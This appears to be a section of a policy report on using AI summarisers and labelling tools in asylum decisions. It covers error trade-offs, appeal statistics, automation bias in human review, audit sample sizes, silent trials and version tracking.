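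The formula treats each claim separately, but applicants and smugglers can respond to the rules. If false accounts often succeed, more people may try them, taking up housing and officials' time that truthful applicants need. Voters who believe that asylum is easy to abuse may also support stricter rules for everyone. A generous threshold could then produce more wrong refusals in the long run than a moderate one. Evans Cameron and colleagues concede part of this argument, writing that a large fall in refusals could lead to political pressure, more claims and less public trust.

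Suppose that each wrong grant encourages enough false claims to produce another half a wrong grant on average, and that those have the same effect in turn. Each original error then leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 wrong grants, including the original. An official who would otherwise use k = 10 should therefore use k = 5, which raises the threshold from 9% to 17%. Even an effect this strong does not justify a threshold of 50%, which would require each wrong grant to lead to ten in total, including the original.

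The Home Office's article doesn't estimate how many successful claims were false, so it can't show how strong the effect is. The lower grant rate can't show this either, because it also reflects events abroad. For Syrians, the rate dropped from 98% to 10% in one year, after the Assad government fell.

Wrong refusals can also damage public trust, for example when a court overturns a large share of them or a returned applicant's death becomes news. Concern for trust is a reason to reduce both kinds of error and to be open about them, but it doesn't by itself show which is worse.

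### One fault in thousands of files

Officials make different mistakes from one another, and a careless official affects only their own cases. A shared tool can make the same mistake in every case that contains the feature it mishandles.

Dates provide a realistic example. Many Afghans and Iranians use a solar calendar whose year begins around 21 March. A common way to convert a year is to add 621, so 1402 becomes 2023. That is right for an arrest in the summer of 1402. But the eleventh month of that year fell in January and February 2024, so an arrest in that month would be dated a year too early.

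Suppose that a summarising tool always added 621 to convert Solar Hijri years to Western ones, and that 5,000 Afghan applicants each reported one arrest, with the arrests spread evenly over the year. The tool would get the year wrong for more than 1,000 of them. Any of those applicants who had given the correct Western date in a questionnaire would appear to have contradicted themselves.

Such a fault can also mislead officials about people whose own summaries are correct. A caseworker who sees many Afghan files with conflicting dates may conclude that Afghans tend to invent arrests, and then doubt the next applicant before the interview begins. A second opinion would not help if the colleague read the same summary.

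Repeated faults are easier to repair than a mistake that one tired official made in a single file, which nobody can search for. Once someone notices the calendar error, a developer can correct it for all future cases, and the authority can search its records for past cases with the same error. That search is only possible if the authority has kept the summaries and recorded which decisions they influenced. The authority also has to notice the fault before it has returned the people concerned. The Home Office decided 96,000 claims in the last year, so even a fault in 1% of files would affect almost a thousand claims before an annual review found it.

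### How often officials already get it wrong

It would be unfair to compare a tool with a perfect official, since real officials can be inconsistent. Evans Cameron and colleagues mention a Canadian adjudicator who reached opposite conclusions in two hearings on the same day, although the claimants were members of one family, feared the same people and relied on the same evidence.

In the UK, appeal results give the best public indication of how many asylum refusals are not upheld when re-examined. The Ministry of Justice reports that judges allowed 39% of the asylum and protection appeals they decided between April and June 2026. This figure excludes cases the Home Office conceded before a judge ruled.

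According to *Regular procedure* (Lenegan, 2026), a report on the British asylum system, the tribunal closed 26,067 asylum appeals in 2025. Judges decided 14,117 of them and allowed 39.5%, or about 5,600. Another 31% of the closed appeals, about 8,100, ended in a withdrawal, in the vast majority of cases because the Home Office had withdrawn its own refusal. The refusal may therefore not have stood in up to 13,700 appeals, just over half of those closed. The true number is lower, because some applicants withdrew their own appeals and the Home Office can refuse a claim again after reconsidering it. The share of closed appeals that ended in a withdrawal rose from 17% at the start of the year to 42% at the end.

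A successful appeal does not prove that the first official made a mistake. The tribunal can hear new evidence, and the applicant's country may have become more dangerous in the meantime. People with strong claims may also be more likely to appeal, so the 39% may not hold for all refusals. The Asylum Information Database's *Overview of statistical practice* warns that first decisions and appeals from the same year concern different applicants. But most appellants can't find a legal aid lawyer, so some sound claims probably fail on appeal too.

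Official checks of asylum decisions have produced very different results. The blog post *A quick one from me on the stats* reports that, in each of two years, the Home Office rated 6% of the decisions it checked as probably wrong or involving special policies. Lenegan reports that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of sampled decisions from the year to May 2025. A badly reasoned decision can still reach the right result, which may explain part of the difference.

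Older claims give a fuller picture because most of their appeals are over. For claims made between 2007 and 2022, the Home Office found that the grant rate after appeals and reconsiderations was on average 20 percentage points higher than at the first decision. If officials first granted 40 of 100 claims and later decisions raised this to 60, a third of the people eventually allowed to stay would have been refused at first. By comparison, the imaginary Tool A wrongly disbelieved 6% of truthful applicants.

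A real tool with Tool A's error rates would therefore be worth having, but no published test shows that one exists. The British summariser can't be compared with officials in this way, because it works alongside them. To be worth having, it would have to prevent more of their mistakes than it adds. Some mistakes also happen before any summary exists. If an interviewer doesn't ask a necessary question, the model has no answer to summarise. Lenegan describes a UNHCR audit of 60 British interviews in which the full basis of the claim was still unclear after 19 of them.

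### The cost of waiting

Delay is the strongest argument for faster tools. A refugee who wins an appeal after 72 weeks has waited that long because of someone else's mistake. Family members left behind may be in danger all that time. Waiting can also make a truthful account seem less credible, because memories change between interviews.

Delay is also expensive for the state, and hotels for asylum seekers cost the UK £9 million a day at their peak. An applicant with a false claim gains from every month of delay, so people who worry about fraud should want quick decisions, and so should people who worry about refugees.

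The longest queue, however, is now for appeals. The number of people waiting for a first decision fell from nearly 119,000 in July 2024 to 41,000 in the Home Office's November 2026 figures. The appeals backlog was around 5,000 to 7,000 cases for several years before 2023 and 19,459 at the end of that year. Jones (2026) reports in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* that it had reached 90,341 by June 2026.

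The tribunal closed about 8,800 asylum appeals between April and June 2026 and received about 11,700. At that rate, it would need two and a half years to clear the backlog even if it received no new appeals. A summary saves a caseworker 23 minutes, but this doesn't shorten the wait for people in the appeal queue.

Deciding claims faster but less accurately could make asylum seekers wait longer overall. Suppose that a tool lets officials decide every claim one week sooner, but also causes some additional wrong refusals, each of which leads to a 72-week appeal. One such refusal in every 72 claims, or 1.4%, would cancel out the time saved. This calculation leaves out the harm to people who lose their appeals and have to leave.

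The UK has already tried a way to save time with less risk to refugees. In February 2023, the Home Office introduced a streamlined process for people from six countries whose claims usually succeeded, including Afghanistan, Eritrea and Syria. Officials could grant these claims without a full interview, and Lenegan reports a large increase in such grants. Errors in a process like this mostly give protection to people who do not qualify.

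An authority could use a model in the same way to find strong claims for a quick grant, while an official who has read the whole transcript decides the rest. When k is high, saving time on grants does much less harm than saving it on refusals. But officials would know which claims the model had not selected, and they might count that against the applicant, even if the model had only processed the interpreter's English badly.

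## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The Home Office's rule that officials decide the claims protects applicants only if officials notice when a tool is wrong and act on it.

### What a reviewer needs

In the earlier example, a summary wrongly reported that Daniel, the invented schoolteacher, gave the police no names. To catch the mistake, a caseworker needs the transcript, time to read it, and enough attention to notice that "apart from my cousin's" changes the meaning. The caseworker also needs the authority to disregard the summary and must not be punished for doing so.

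British caseworkers can open the transcript, but officials can't check the output of some tools. For example, if dialect-recognition software returns a low percentage for Syria, a German official who speaks no Arabic can't tell from the recording whether the software is wrong.

Reviewers also need enough time, which is harder to provide. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied a Los Angeles court where companies that buy old debts ask to win because the debtor never responded. A file averages 55 pages, about as long as a British asylum transcript. Court attorneys have roughly four minutes to check it against more than a dozen requirements, while the researchers' trained assistants took 14 minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, which the court had reviewed without AI, it had rejected none, although 6 had defects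 that should have ruled out a judgment, such as missing proof of who owned the debt.

Errors are hard to recognise when the output reads well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people act on wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems that a system fails to flag. If a summary leaves out a death threat, no sentence in it looks wrong, so the caseworker has to notice the omission.

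Formal authority to overrule the AI may also have little effect. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on interviews about AI-supported hiring and lending. Professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A British caseworker may set a summary aside, but an hour spent rereading counts against the productivity target. An American officer will have to explain wrongly ignoring a fraud flag, but can blame the software after following a mistaken one.

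If each of the five conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in 59% of cases (0.9⁵). At the same rates, the real share would probably be a little higher, because the failures tend to occur together. For example, an official who has no time to read the transcript also won't spot the error in it.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. They found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, as a caseworker with several open files does.

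People's tendency to follow an algorithm's incorrect advice is often small. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public did so in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. The figure for the public is 143 cases in a sample of 1,592, which apparently includes people who received correct advice. If so, the rate was higher among those who received incorrect advice. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring correct advice.

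*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did a task from their own field. Studies with a similar set-up that did find the bias had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers who had little reason to take care over tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. This is encouraging, because caseworkers are doing their own job. But few experiments tested experts who had a backlog and a weekly target.

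Professionals can also resist a tool and still pass on its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Each participant judged 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

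Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when an applicant led by two grade points, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the overall result because it pushed decisions slightly in the same direction in every case. Professionals who worked alone favoured women, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

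Reviewers may also rely on a tool selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers tested a mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. If caseworkers behave the same way, a caseworker who already doubts Daniel will accept a summary in which he contradicts himself, but check a summary that supports him more carefully. The caseworker would then correct errors that help Daniel and miss errors that hurt him.

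The best result for human review comes from the Los Angeles project. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review files with or without it, up to 12 files each, with a limit of ten minutes per file. The table gives the share of correct judgments on four of the seven requirements, with the average of all seven in the last row:

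| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

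### How many errors remain

A simple formula shows what review can achieve:

errors left = tool's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. If caseworkers caught 60% of these, an assumed figure, 3.6% of all summaries (0.09 × 0.40) would have flaws that went unnoticed. Out of 20,000 summaries, 1,800 would be flawed and caseworkers would miss 720 of them.

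The errors that caseworkers miss are likely to be the ones that are harder to spot. Suppose that two-thirds of the bad summaries have obvious faults, such as the wrong country, and caseworkers catch 90% of those. The other third have subtle faults, like the missing cousin, and caseworkers catch none. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but five out of six of the bad summaries they miss have a subtle fault.

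The formula also assumes that reviewers only remove errors. In Los Angeles, the AI alone was wrong on 7.3% of judgments, and students with the AI were wrong on 6.3%. If the students caught more than half of the AI's mistakes, fewer than 3.7 points of those errors were left. The remaining 2.6 points or more must be new errors, made when students overrode correct advice or ran out of time. The full formula is therefore:

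errors left = (tool's error rate × share missed) + (share of correct outputs × share wrongly overridden)

Wrongly distrusting a model's accurate output matters less for summaries than for recommendations. A caseworker who distrusts an accurate summary will usually go back to the transcript, which takes time but does not by itself put a mistake in the file.

A more accurate tool can also make its reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain. Suppose a caseworker handles ten summaries a month and stays for 11 months, which is typical in the Home Office. At a 9% error rate, about ten of those summaries will be faulty. At 1%, only about one will be, and the caseworker may come to expect that checking will find nothing. In the pilot, reviewing a transcript with the help of a summary took about 49 minutes. At that pace, even a caseworker who caught every error would spend about 9 hours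 reviewing for each error found at the 9% rate, and about 82 hours at the 1% rate.

If the error rate halved from 9% to 4.5% but the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the rate of uncaught errors would be 0.045 × 0.80 = 3.6%, the same as before. The Home Office has published no catch rate, so nobody can say whether asylum officials' catch rate would fall that far.

Its pilot could not have produced one, because specialists had already removed the faulty summaries they found. Each official also used the tool on only a few cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a judge may rely more on an algorithm when more cases carry its recommendation. If officials respond to summaries in the same way, a small trial will overstate how alert they would be after a national rollout.

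### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks governments rely far too much on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that the policies themselves cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

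Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do the job it gives them. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency used the tool. The British summariser would not currently meet these requirements, because its pilot did not measure how many errors users caught and relied partly on their own impression that the summaries had not influenced them.

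Despite the critique, keeping a human in the loop is still the standard answer in current US proposals for government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

Others accept much of Green's evidence but want to improve human oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes institutions that do not assume overseers are reliable. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls many common assumptions about human oversight overly optimistic, but says oversight can be meaningful if it is carefully designed.

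The Los Angeles trial is the strongest evidence against the claim that people can't do this work, since reviewers and software together did better than either alone. However, the students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist, quotations to verify and more than twice the time that court staff get. The trial therefore supports reviews organised that way, but not rules that merely state that a human decides, which are the kind Green mainly criticises.

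### Ways to organise the review

Officials could read the file and form a view before they see any AI output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this order with pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure did not change how often the experts gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

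Even people who formed a view first therefore sometimes abandoned a correct judgment because of the AI, although this happened in only 7% of assessments. The balance of 29 to 38 also depends on how often the AI was wrong, so a more accurate one might have helped more than it hurt. In asylum work, having officials form a view before reading a summary would use up most of the time the summary is supposed to save. They could still use the summary to check their memory of a long transcript.

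Linking each statement to its source takes fewer resources. The Los Angeles assistant first extracts quotations from the file. A program then searches for each one in the original document and discards any it can't find, and the model writes its explanation from the remaining quotations. This prevents the model from relying on invented quotations, though it can still misread real ones. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while explanations that helped them check the evidence could reduce this effect.

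But a link can't help with a threat that the summary omits, because there is no sentence to attach it to. Highlighting the important passages in the transcript might work better, since the reader can see the surrounding text. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others, in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality. Summaries alone made the students neither faster nor better, which raises doubts about the Home Office's decision to use summaries and leave out the references.

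An authority could also require a second reader whenever an official disbelieves an applicant. This would put the extra effort where mistakes do the most harm. If each reader independently caught 60% of errors, the error rate would fall to 0.09 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.4%. The second reader would have to work from the transcript, because two people who read the same faulty summary tend to make the same mistake. It would also help to hide the first official's conclusion, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did when a third expert settled disagreements over the Danish labels.

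A second full reading of the transcript for every refusal would add an average of 37 minutes per claim, more than the 23 minutes the summary saves. This estimate assumes that reading a transcript without a summary takes about 72 minutes and that about 52% of claims are refused, as British officials did at first decision in the year to June 2025. Limiting the second reading to refusals based on disbelief, or to the passages that the refusal cites, would reduce the added time.

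Managers can also check whether review is happening. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits to find people who approve AI recommendations faster than anyone could check them. For the highest-stakes decisions, it suggests requiring written reasons instead of a click to accept or reject. Review time is easy to measure, but an official who knows about the audit can inflate it by leaving a transcript open while doing something else.

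### Sending disagreements to experts

When several models label the same text, reviewers can use disagreements between them to find possible errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest labelling decisions automatically when the models agree and sending the rest to an expert. They did not test this, but their results allow an estimate. All 15 combinations of model and prompt gave the same label to 145 of the 200 test decisions, and 144 of those labels were correct. An expert would have had to read the other 55. If the expert labelled all of these correctly, one error would remain, compared with 11 for the best single combination.

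That is an excellent result for a research project, even though experts would have to read nearly 3,000 of the 10,817 published decisions. The remaining error is case 919, which all 15 combinations got wrong. Because the models agreed, disagreement could not reveal the error, and the label would have looked especially reliable.

Reviewers could also check a random sample of unanimous cases, but the sample would need to be large. Checking 20 of the 145 would have had only a 14% chance of including case 919. It helps to concentrate on the labels that matter most, as Rehaag did with the Canadian refugee decisions. Rehaag checked 100 randomly chosen decisions, then 25 that the model had labelled as late claims, the group that a time limit on claims would affect. Rehaag also had the model label 585 decisions twice with identical settings. The timing label was the same in 94% of them, so running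 even one model twice can help identify decisions that deserve a second look.

This method is harder to apply to summaries. Two models can describe the same arrest in different words, so a person or another program has to decide whether the descriptions conflict. The models may also make the same errors. If they all tend to drop short exceptions, they could all summarize Daniel's interview as though he gave no names.

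### Software that checks the official

The official can also decide first and then have software look for problems. Suppose a caseworker drafts a refusal on the grounds that Daniel changed the date of his arrest. Before the decision goes out, a program could show the relevant passages from the questionnaire and the transcript side by side, and the caseworker would see that the police came twice. If the program were wrong, the caseworker would lose a few minutes, but no false statement would enter the file. Too many false alarms would still do harm, because officials would learn to dismiss them.

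Writing for Verfassungsblog, Hertz and colleagues suggest prompting officials about parts of a case they commonly overlook and about biases linked to particular types of claim. Officials could also be prompted to give fuller reasons. Hertz and colleagues think such tools could serve as "training wheels" for new decision-makers, which would suit a workforce with high turnover. They report no trial of these tools.

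Flags for unusual patterns in officials' decisions need careful design. An official who refuses 52% of claims would refuse ten in a row about once in 700 sets of ten, if the claims arrived in random order. But an authority may give one official a batch of weak claims from the same country, and a run of ten refusals would then not be a sign of bias.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) makes a similar proposal for judges. It argues that the effects of training against implicit bias usually wear off within hours or days, so a prompt at the moment of decision might work better. But in its tests, answers varied too much between models and between runs for courts to use the models yet.

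The Danish XAI-CRED project may eventually provide evidence from asylum cases. The University of Copenhagen plans to analyse about 16,000 full case files from 1995 to 2020, using eye-tracking among other methods. The last of the project's five stages is feedback, which its funder, Villum Fonden, describes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Credibility in Asylum Decision-making (XAI-CRED)* as a way to enrich human decision-making.

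Until then, the evidence is indirect and mixed. The fair AI in the hiring and lending experiment removed the professionals' gender bias but not their nationality bias, which is more worrying in an asylum office. The Dutch police officers followed advice that matched their own judgment, but a tool for checking officials is useful mainly when its advice differs from theirs.

Prompts about checkable facts look more promising than prompts about bias. In Los Angeles, students without the assistant caught 61% of requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, and students with it caught 94%, although the gain comes from only a few different files. The assistant could show them the two amounts. Similarly, a program could show reviewers the two dates behind an alleged conflict in a refusal.

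## Testing and auditing a tool before and during use

Officials can make up for a tool's errors only if somebody knows roughly how many it makes and what kind. An authority has to find this out before its officials rely on the tool, and keep checking afterwards because both the tool and the claims change.

### Defining the use and the errors

An audit begins with a written statement of what the tool is for, who will use it and which uses the authority forbids. For a summariser, the statement might allow officials to use summaries to navigate a transcript, but forbid them to quote a summary in a refusal or ask the tool whether the applicant is credible. A test covers only the use it imitates, so testing the tool as a guide to the transcript does not show that it can replace the transcript. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists questions for outside auditors, including one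 about unintended uses. An obvious example is an official who is short of time copying sentences from a summary into a decision letter.

The next step is to write a codebook that defines the labels for a labelling tool, or the types of error for a summariser. Most summary errors would fall into four types: wrong facts, missing facts, invented statements and lost qualifications. For example, the summary of Daniel's interview lost a qualification when it dropped the words "apart from my cousin's". The codebook should also have coders record whether each error makes the applicant look more or less credible.

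Each error also needs a severity grade. In the Danish study, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had an expert grade the models' mistakes partly by whether a colleague might have made them. That works for research, but an understandable mistake can still cause an applicant's claim to fail. In live casework, an error should count as severe if it could change what the official concludes about a central fact or about the danger the applicant would face on return.

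The authority then sets the highest acceptable rate for each type of error, with stricter limits for errors that do more harm. It has to do this before the test, because otherwise it could declare whatever rate the tool achieved to be acceptable.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The auditor should draw test cases at random from recent claims, including the long, badly interpreted and confusing ones. Published decisions are a poor substitute because they may have details removed. To protect applicants, the Danish Refugee Appeals Board replaces many dates, ages and places with square brackets in decisions from 2010 or later, so a tool that gets dates wrong in real files could still do well on these texts.

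Two experts who had no part in building the tool then check each case separately. To check a summary, they should read the transcript and list the facts that matter before they open the summary, so that they notice what is missing. A third expert settles disagreements without seeing the first two answers. The developer should not see the test cases, so that nobody can adjust the prompt to fit them.

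### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that a tool makes a severe error in a share p of all cases. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains no severe error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who finds none can rule out any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline value is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

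highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

If a tool makes no severe errors in a test of 200 cases, its true severe error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without a severe error. For an authority that decides 96,000 claims a year, as the Home Office did, a 1.5% rate would mean 1,440 severe errors a year, compared with 96 at 0.1%.

If the test does turn up severe errors, it needs more cases to support the same conclusion:

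| Severe errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

In the Danish test, the vote among 15 combinations of model and prompt produced 200 labels, two of which the expert called unacceptable errors. That result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%, or about 13 to 390 unacceptable labels across all 10,817 published decisions.

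Wrongly negative labels are even harder to measure, because they can only occur when the Board believed the applicant, and the Danish test set has only about 63 such decisions. Even a model that labeled all 63 correctly could have a true error rate of almost 5% on decisions of this kind. To find 3,000 of them, the experts would have to label about 9,500 decisions, nearly the whole collection.

A strict test can also reject a good tool. If the true rate of severe errors is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 cases has only about a 22% chance of containing none. To avoid rejecting such a tool, an authority needs a larger sample in which a few errors are allowed. It should choose the sample size beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will pass too many bad tools.

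### Comparing groups of applicants

Because an average can hide gaps between groups, the report of a test should give the full table of errors by type and severity, and split it by nationality, language, interpreter use, gender and type of claim. These invented results for 1,200 summaries show part of such a table:

| Severe errors | With interpreter (600 cases) | Without interpreter (600 cases) |
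|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 20 | 10 |
| Missing fact | 15 | 9 |
| Invented statement | 1 | 0 |
| Lost qualification | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 48 (8%) | 24 (4%) |

The overall rate is 6%, but applicants who used an interpreter had twice the risk of the others. The gap in the whole caseload could plausibly be between about 1 and 7 percentage points. The authority could not tell the cause from the table, since interviews with an interpreter may also be longer or involve different countries, but it would know to examine those interviews.

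The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 4% and 8%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 550

A test of 200 cases can reliably detect only large differences in error rates between nationalities. With 50 cases from each of four nationalities, if the error rate for one was 4%, the rate for another would have to be about 22% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

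Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter threshold can keep that chance near 5%, but it raises the number of cases needed per group from 550 to about 1,050. Alternatively, the auditor can treat any gap as provisional and test it on new cases.

To get enough cases from a small group, the auditor has to include more of them than a random draw would, and then correct the overall rate to account for this. If only 10% of real applicants use an interpreter, the overall rate of severe errors in the example is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.4%, not 6%. Some languages will have too few speakers for any useful test. The auditor should report this, and the authority could choose not to use the tool for claims in those languages until it has more evidence, although those applicants would then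 miss any benefit.

The auditor should also repeat the test with reworded prompts and with each new version of the model, since small changes can alter individual results. This takes little work for a labelling tool. If a new version changes 4% of the labels on 3,000 decisions that experts have already labelled, a program can find the 120 changes and compare them with the experts' labels. Retesting a summariser requires experts to read much more, because a new version may reword almost every summary.

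### The Canadian study of late claims

Rehaag's study of Bill C-12 is a good example of how to check model labels for research. Under this Canadian law, passed in March 2026, people who claim asylum more than a year after they first entered the country no longer get a hearing before the refugee tribunal. Instead, an immigration officer usually decides their case on paper. Rehaag found that 41.5% of these late claims involved persecution based on gender or sexual orientation, compared with 31.1% of timely claims.

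A Qwen model that runs on a single server labelled 32,462 decisions. To check it, Rehaag drew 600 decisions at random and had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, label them too and note the passage that supported each answer. Rehaag refined the Qwen model's instructions on half of these decisions and held back the rest. The two models agreed as follows:

| Question | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Does this court case review a refugee tribunal's decision? | 200 of 200 (100%) |
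| Did the claimant succeed? | 554 of 555 (99.8%) |
| What was the claim based on? | 535 of 555 (96.4%) |
| Was the claim late, timely or unclear? | 503 of 555 (90.6%) |

Timing was the hardest question. Claude labelled 46 claims as late, and the Qwen model gave the same label to only 37 of them. Qwen labelled only two other claims as late.

No human labelled the 600 decisions, and two models can make the same mistake. Rehaag read 125 other decisions, 100 chosen at random and 25 that the model had labelled "late". In the random sample, Rehaag found 292 of the 293 labels to be reasonable readings of the text, but only eight of those decisions were labelled "late". Rehaag rejected that label in one of the 25 decisions added to check it, so 32 of the 33 "late" labels across both samples were reasonable.

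Rehaag acknowledges that "reasonable" is a lenient standard. In eleven decisions, Rehaag would have answered "unclear" but accepted the model's answer of "timely" as defensible. If these counted as errors, the model's score on timing in the random sample would drop from 84 out of 84 to 73, or 87%. Rehaag was also the only reviewer and knew the expected findings.

Reading decisions by hand showed that the program that selected court decisions had missed 5 to 7% of the relevant ones, mostly older judgments that did not name the tribunal's division. Comparing labels could not have revealed this. Rehaag widened the search and had the model label another 1,995 decisions. An auditor of a live tool should also check for missing documents, such as letters from lawyers that never reach the summariser.

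These checks are enough for Rehaag's purpose. Missed late claims make the group smaller but do not by themselves create a difference between types of claim. Other researchers can also rerun the study from the published code, data and instructions.

Checking 33 labels would not be enough to let a model decide who gets a hearing. After the law passed, the immigration department began writing to about 30,000 people whose claims it presumed to be too late. Nobody has proposed choosing them with a model like Rehaag's, but if the department had done so, some letters could have been sent in error. With 32 of 33 labels acceptable, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 15.8%, so between about 30 and 4,700 people could have received the letter without good grounds. The date of a claim is also much simpler to determine than whether an official believed the applicant.

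### Running the tool silently

A tool that passes a test on old cases may still fail on new ones. In a silent trial, the tool processes new cases as they come in, while staff work as usual without seeing its output. Hospitals use this method to test medical AI. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for such trials, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney is blocked. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance. No patient's care had depended on this faulty version. The babies' ages and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images were in a different format. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC recovered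 to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. An asylum tool could fail because of similarly mundane changes, such as a new transcript template or a sudden rise in claims from one country.

Public services can also run silent trials. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports on a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials went on allocating rental assistance in the usual way. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and the existing system had missed 17 of them. Later events showed which predictions were correct, but they rarely show whether a credibility assessment was. A silent trial of an asylum summariser is still possible because auditors can compare each summary with its transcript straight away.

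Asylum authorities would have to work out many details of silent trials themselves. Medicine has far more experience with these trials, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found that hospitals run them in hugely different ways, with no clear guidelines.

Officials don't see the tool's output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show how they will react to it. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore argues that success in a silent trial does not by itself justify live use. The next step in its plan is a trial in which clinicians see the output but keep control. Departments could start at different times, for example, so that researchers can compare them. Each step needs acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named people in charge and a way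 to return to the old system. An asylum authority could adopt the same plan and test how many errors its officials catch by planting some in closed cases, since planting them in live claims would endanger applicants.

### Keeping track of versions

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and settings, and any of these can change without the user noticing. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models for others. None gave customers a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published evaluation. A provider can also change the hidden instructions or route requests differently without changing the model's public name.

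Rehaag avoided unannounced model changes by using a downloadable model, which stays the same until its user replaces it. The British tools run on GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, according to Open Rights Group, so the Home Office presumably depends on its suppliers to tell it about some changes. A contract can require notice of changes and a fixed version of the model. It should also guarantee the right to test, because six of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* had terms that restricted performance testing or banned competitive uses in ways that might discourage testing.

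The authority can look for unannounced changes by running the same set of old transcripts through the tool every day. It first needs to know how much the output varies when nothing has changed, since identical settings do not always give identical answers. A sudden increase in that variation would justify repeating the full test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that prompts and document collections also change after release, so the authority also has to repeat its tests after its own changes.

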